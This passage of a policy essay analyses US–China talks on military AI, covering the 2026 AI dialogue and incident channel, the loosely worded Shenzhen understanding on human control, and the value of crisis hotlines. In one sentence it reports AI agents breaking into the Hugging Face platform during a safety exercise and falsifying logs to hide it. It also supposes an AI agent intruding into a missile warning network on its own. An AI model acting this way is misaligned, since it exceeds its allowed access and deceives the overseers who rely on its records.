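Six months later an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon. The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defense ministry later complained that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Most of the military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore them. Policy officials met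 in January 2024, the maritime talks followed in April, and regional commanders spoke in September, more than two years after Pelosi's trip.

Beijing can use contact as leverage because Washington wants it more. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, and American officials have long asked for rules and hotlines to keep encounters there from escalating. Chinese officials reply that the patrols are the danger. They have compared crisis hotlines to a seat belt for a driver who intends to speed. Schelling saw the same logic behind a refusal to discuss limits in advance.

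Refusing to talk is also a way to punish and to bargain. In 2022 Beijing listed cancelled talks among its countermeasures. In 2023 its new defence minister, Li Shangfu, declined to meet Austin while Li was under American sanctions, which meant Washington might have to make a concession to get an ordinary meeting.

Some of the silence probably has more ordinary causes. A Chinese officer who answered the phone in the first hour of a crisis would have little authority to speak until the Party leadership had settled its position, and the purge of the high command has left fewer people who would dare to speak before then. An American president could not tell from an unanswered call whether Beijing was applying pressure or still arguing about what to say.

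None of these episodes involved fighting between the two countries. If they were firing missiles at each other, Beijing would be in danger too and might want to talk much sooner. But in the first hours, when a misunderstanding about an automated weapon would do the most harm, Chinese officials would be following habits they formed in peacetime.

### The promises before Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). China's account included the same point.

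That sentence names only one decision and one kind of weapon, so there is little room to argue about what would break it. The word "maintain" implies that people were already in control, so neither government had to change anything. The sentence doesn't cover software that warns of an attack or recommends nuclear targets.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to a plan for more talks. The White House stated the aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported a few days later that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. Both governments were worried about misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Washington and Beijing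 defined strategic stability differently and gave different accounts of the summit's economic results. The White House mentioned rare earths, for example, while China's main account did not name them.

Before Xi came to Washington in September 2026, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Reuters reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals.

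The two governments then published nearly identical terms. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items but keeps the term "AI". The timing also differs slightly, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

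Neither passage mentions weapons. Beijing's separate account of the leaders' meeting added that "AI must be kept under human control", which could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but Xinhua listed this agreement separately from the AI dialogue.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

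Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent gave two versions of the result on CNBC, both of which appear in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the second, the two sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

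Trump told reporters on the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which suggested that most of the work was still to come. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. "Human control" may also mean something different in Beijing. Lonergan notes that China regards AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's security as well as to international stability, so a Chinese official could use the phrase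 mainly about domestic technology.

The agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That day, Trump and Xi did agree to a joint text with Vladimir Putin of Russia. Global Times published it in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI.

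The gap may exist because Xi accepted a limit on military AI in private but preferred not to bind the PLA in public. Or he may have repeated his general line about human control, which Bessent then made more specific. The second explanation seems a little more likely, because China had used almost the same wording in September, before anyone spoke of a military agreement. But officials often leave private understandings out of their public accounts, so the first remains possible.

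Either way, the Shenzhen understanding is a weaker promise than the one Roosevelt obtained in 1939, when each government gave its own public answer to his appeal not to bomb civilians. If an American official accused China of breaking the understanding, Beijing could reply that it had never agreed to its wording.

The understanding also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves, and Trump has two years left in office. He told Xi that they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship and expect to meet again in December, so they will soon have a chance to put something about AI in writing.

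### What "major" and "involved" leave open

Taken literally, Bessent's first version prohibits AI from making any military decision, while the second prohibits it only from launching a major operation. Governments do not start major operations without a person giving the order. The second version would still rule out fully automatic nuclear retaliation, but it would not limit what a fleet's drones did once an admiral had ordered the fleet to fight.

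| Situation | "Involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | "No major military operation… launched without a human" |
|---|---|---|
| Software orders a nuclear launch | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A drone boat that has lost contact fires at an enemy drone | Forbidden, unless switching the boat on counts as involvement | Allowed, because the action is small |
| Drones choose which ships to hit in a battle an admiral has ordered | Forbidden, unless approving the battle plan counts | Allowed |
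| An AI agent breaks into a missile warning network by itself | Forbidden, unless approving the general mission counts | Depends on whether an intrusion is a major operation |
| Officers approve 1,000 targets that software has ranked | Allowed | Allowed |

The word "major" sets a limit of degree, the kind Schelling thought enemies would find hard to keep. Sinking a troop ship is plainly major, while shooting down a drone probably isn't. But the India–Pakistan fighting of 2025 went from drones to missile strikes on air bases within days. The two sides may also judge the same act differently. An American officer might consider a covert intrusion into a Chinese satellite network minor spying, while the Chinese officers who found it could take it for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces.

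The word "involved" is looser than "in the loop" or "on the loop". It could describe an officer who examines each target, one who watches a screen, or one who chose the settings before the weapon left port. The Israeli officers who said they spent 20 seconds on each name were involved, and so were the Americans who approved the strike on the school in Minab. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He expects fatal AI mistakes to recur until one is catastrophic enough to force a change.

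Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, as with other limits on software, because they could see an attack but not whether anyone had approved it. Even the government responsible might not know at first. If a drone boat fired while out of contact, its commanders would have to recover the boat or its records to find out why.

Neither government, in its account of the agreement, said what would follow a breach. The victim could complain, retaliate or stop observing the limit too, and the violator has no way of knowing which to expect. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition in AI, and the Pentagon is still preparing its Autonomous Warfare Command.

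A loose promise can still be useful to officials inside a government. An official who wants a stricter approval rule for drones can now cite something the president is said to have agreed with Xi. If the official's superiors also want the rule, that could influence decisions about equipment and training over the next year, but the promise would matter much less in the middle of a battle.

### Did the dialogue meet, and does the channel work?

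On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted a speech in which Bessent said the United States had established "a new dialogue" with China on AI. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious AI incidents, so the channel was apparently unfinished about a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

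It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. VOA had reported that officials would probably hold it during or around the APEC summit, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting by early December. They may have met without announcing it, or they may count the conversation between Trump and Xi as the dialogue. There is no public sign that the incident channel is ready for use or that anyone has used it.

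After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two would then need to agree on how bad an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

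These experts mostly had civilian incidents in mind. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent entering the other country's computer systems without permission. VOA cited a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested accidents that cause serious harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command and control.

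If a drone fired by mistake in the Taiwan Strait, the incident might not fit either the AI channel or the military channels. The AI channel grew out of talks led by economic officials and seems best suited to runaway software. The military channels deal with ships and aircraft, and public accounts of them do not mention AI.

Those military channels were at least active in November. Global Times (2026) reports that the two armed forces held their fourth working group meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They then met in Shanghai, during the week of the Shenzhen summit, to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The article mentions no signed version of the crisis memorandum promised in September. Earlier in the year, the general who commands China's Eastern Theatre, which faces Taiwan, led a delegation to a conference in Canada. The delegation held meetings with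 several countries, including the United States. Knowing him would be very useful to an American admiral in a crisis, if Beijing allowed him to answer.

Beijing might not keep the AI channel open either. Triolo thought it could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protected the sensitive information that passed through it. But in 2022 China suspended climate talks over a dispute about Taiwan, even though climate change threatens both countries.

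### How much a call would be worth

A channel has to do more than connect two people, because the person who answers has to decide whether to believe the caller. Suppose an American drone boat sinks a Chinese coast guard ship, and Beijing thinks a malfunction and a deliberate attack are equally likely. After a real malfunction, Washington would call within an hour 90 percent of the time. After a deliberate attack it might still call and claim a malfunction, say 60 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. Once the call has come, the chance that the sinking was a malfunction is

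(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The call has raised Beijing's estimate only from 50 to 60 percent, because a liar would often call too. If no call comes, the estimate falls much further:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2.

So the main value of a call, on these numbers, is that it avoids the suspicion silence would cause. Sending the boat's records as well would add far more. If Washington could fake such records convincingly after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, the estimate would rise to 90 percent. But the records would show Beijing how an American weapon recognises its targets, which the US Navy would be very reluctant to do.

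If the roles were reversed, and a Chinese drone sank an American ship and Beijing said nothing, Washington would learn almost nothing from the silence, because Beijing tends to stay silent whatever has happened. Washington's estimate of the chance that the sinking was deliberate would remain near 50 percent. The American president would then have to choose between retaliating, possibly for an accident, and leaving other ships exposed if the sinking was deliberate.

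Enemies have believed each other in worse conditions, as the opposing commanders did about the gas release at Anzio. Both wanted to avoid a gas war, and they had a way to exchange messages. Washington and Beijing might also want to avoid a nuclear war, but they would need a way to talk before a misunderstanding occurred.

### Confidence-building, with few limits attached

Lonergan, writing two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, classes the AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, in the hope of preventing accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, since they would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between the two countries, and they have no means of enforcement or verification.

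That is a modest aim, but the Cold War shows that such measures can help. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so in 1963 their governments set up a direct link for written messages. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israel attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and said it had done so by mistake. Washington used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. The message removed one reason for the Soviet navy to misread the flights, although it did not limit either side's weapons.

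The hotline was useful because Moscow read the messages. A Chinese government that regards silence as leverage might not read them in time. AI adds a new difficulty, because the official who makes the call may not understand why the system acted as it did. In 1967 the American president knew where the aircraft were going, but a president whose drones had misfired might only be able to guess at the cause in the first hour.

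The Shenzhen understanding does not fit neatly into Lonergan's category. Bessent describes it as limiting how armed forces may behave, which a hotline does not do. But it has none of the mechanisms that make an arms control agreement credible, and because the two governments describe it differently, it does little to make either more transparent.

The unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019 have produced more specific ideas. One is that a human should have to authorise any cyberattack on nuclear command and control. This would be easier to accept than Kahl's idea of keeping AI out of such attacks entirely, because a president could still order one, but it would also protect less. An officer could approve a broad search for weaknesses in Chinese military satellites, and an AI agent could then disable a satellite that carried nuclear orders without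 anyone intending it. To prevent that, the rule would have to require separate approval for each network.

The group's other main proposal was a hotline for AI incidents, which the two governments have now agreed to in outline. Brookings (2026) says these talks have survived because of mutual interest rather than trust, and that they let experts explore a subject before their governments have settled positions. The experts cannot commit anyone, so the September agreement is probably the most they could have hoped for.

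Beijing has been slower to say what it wants from the official dialogue. A commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, complains that the lack of a clear public agenda, apparently China's, has left the United States to shape much of the discussion. A Chinese scholar summarised by the newsletter aisafetychina wants the dialogue to cover incident reporting, crisis communication and red lines for AI in nuclear command. She insists on reciprocity and says China will not accept a risk-assessment framework defined by Washington alone. Her list overlaps a good deal with American proposals, so the harder problem may be finding a version that each government can accept without seeming to adopt the other's terms.

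Nuclear talks face a similar obstacle. The Shenzhen declaration promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which could be a natural place to discuss AI in warning systems. The next day, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) described three-way negotiations as "neither fair nor realistic" for now, because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the other two. Talks about warning systems would require China to reveal something about its forces, but not to reduce them.

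The United Nations offers no quick alternative. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but no treaty on these weapons is in force. The experts' latest mandate ran until the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing can block a text.
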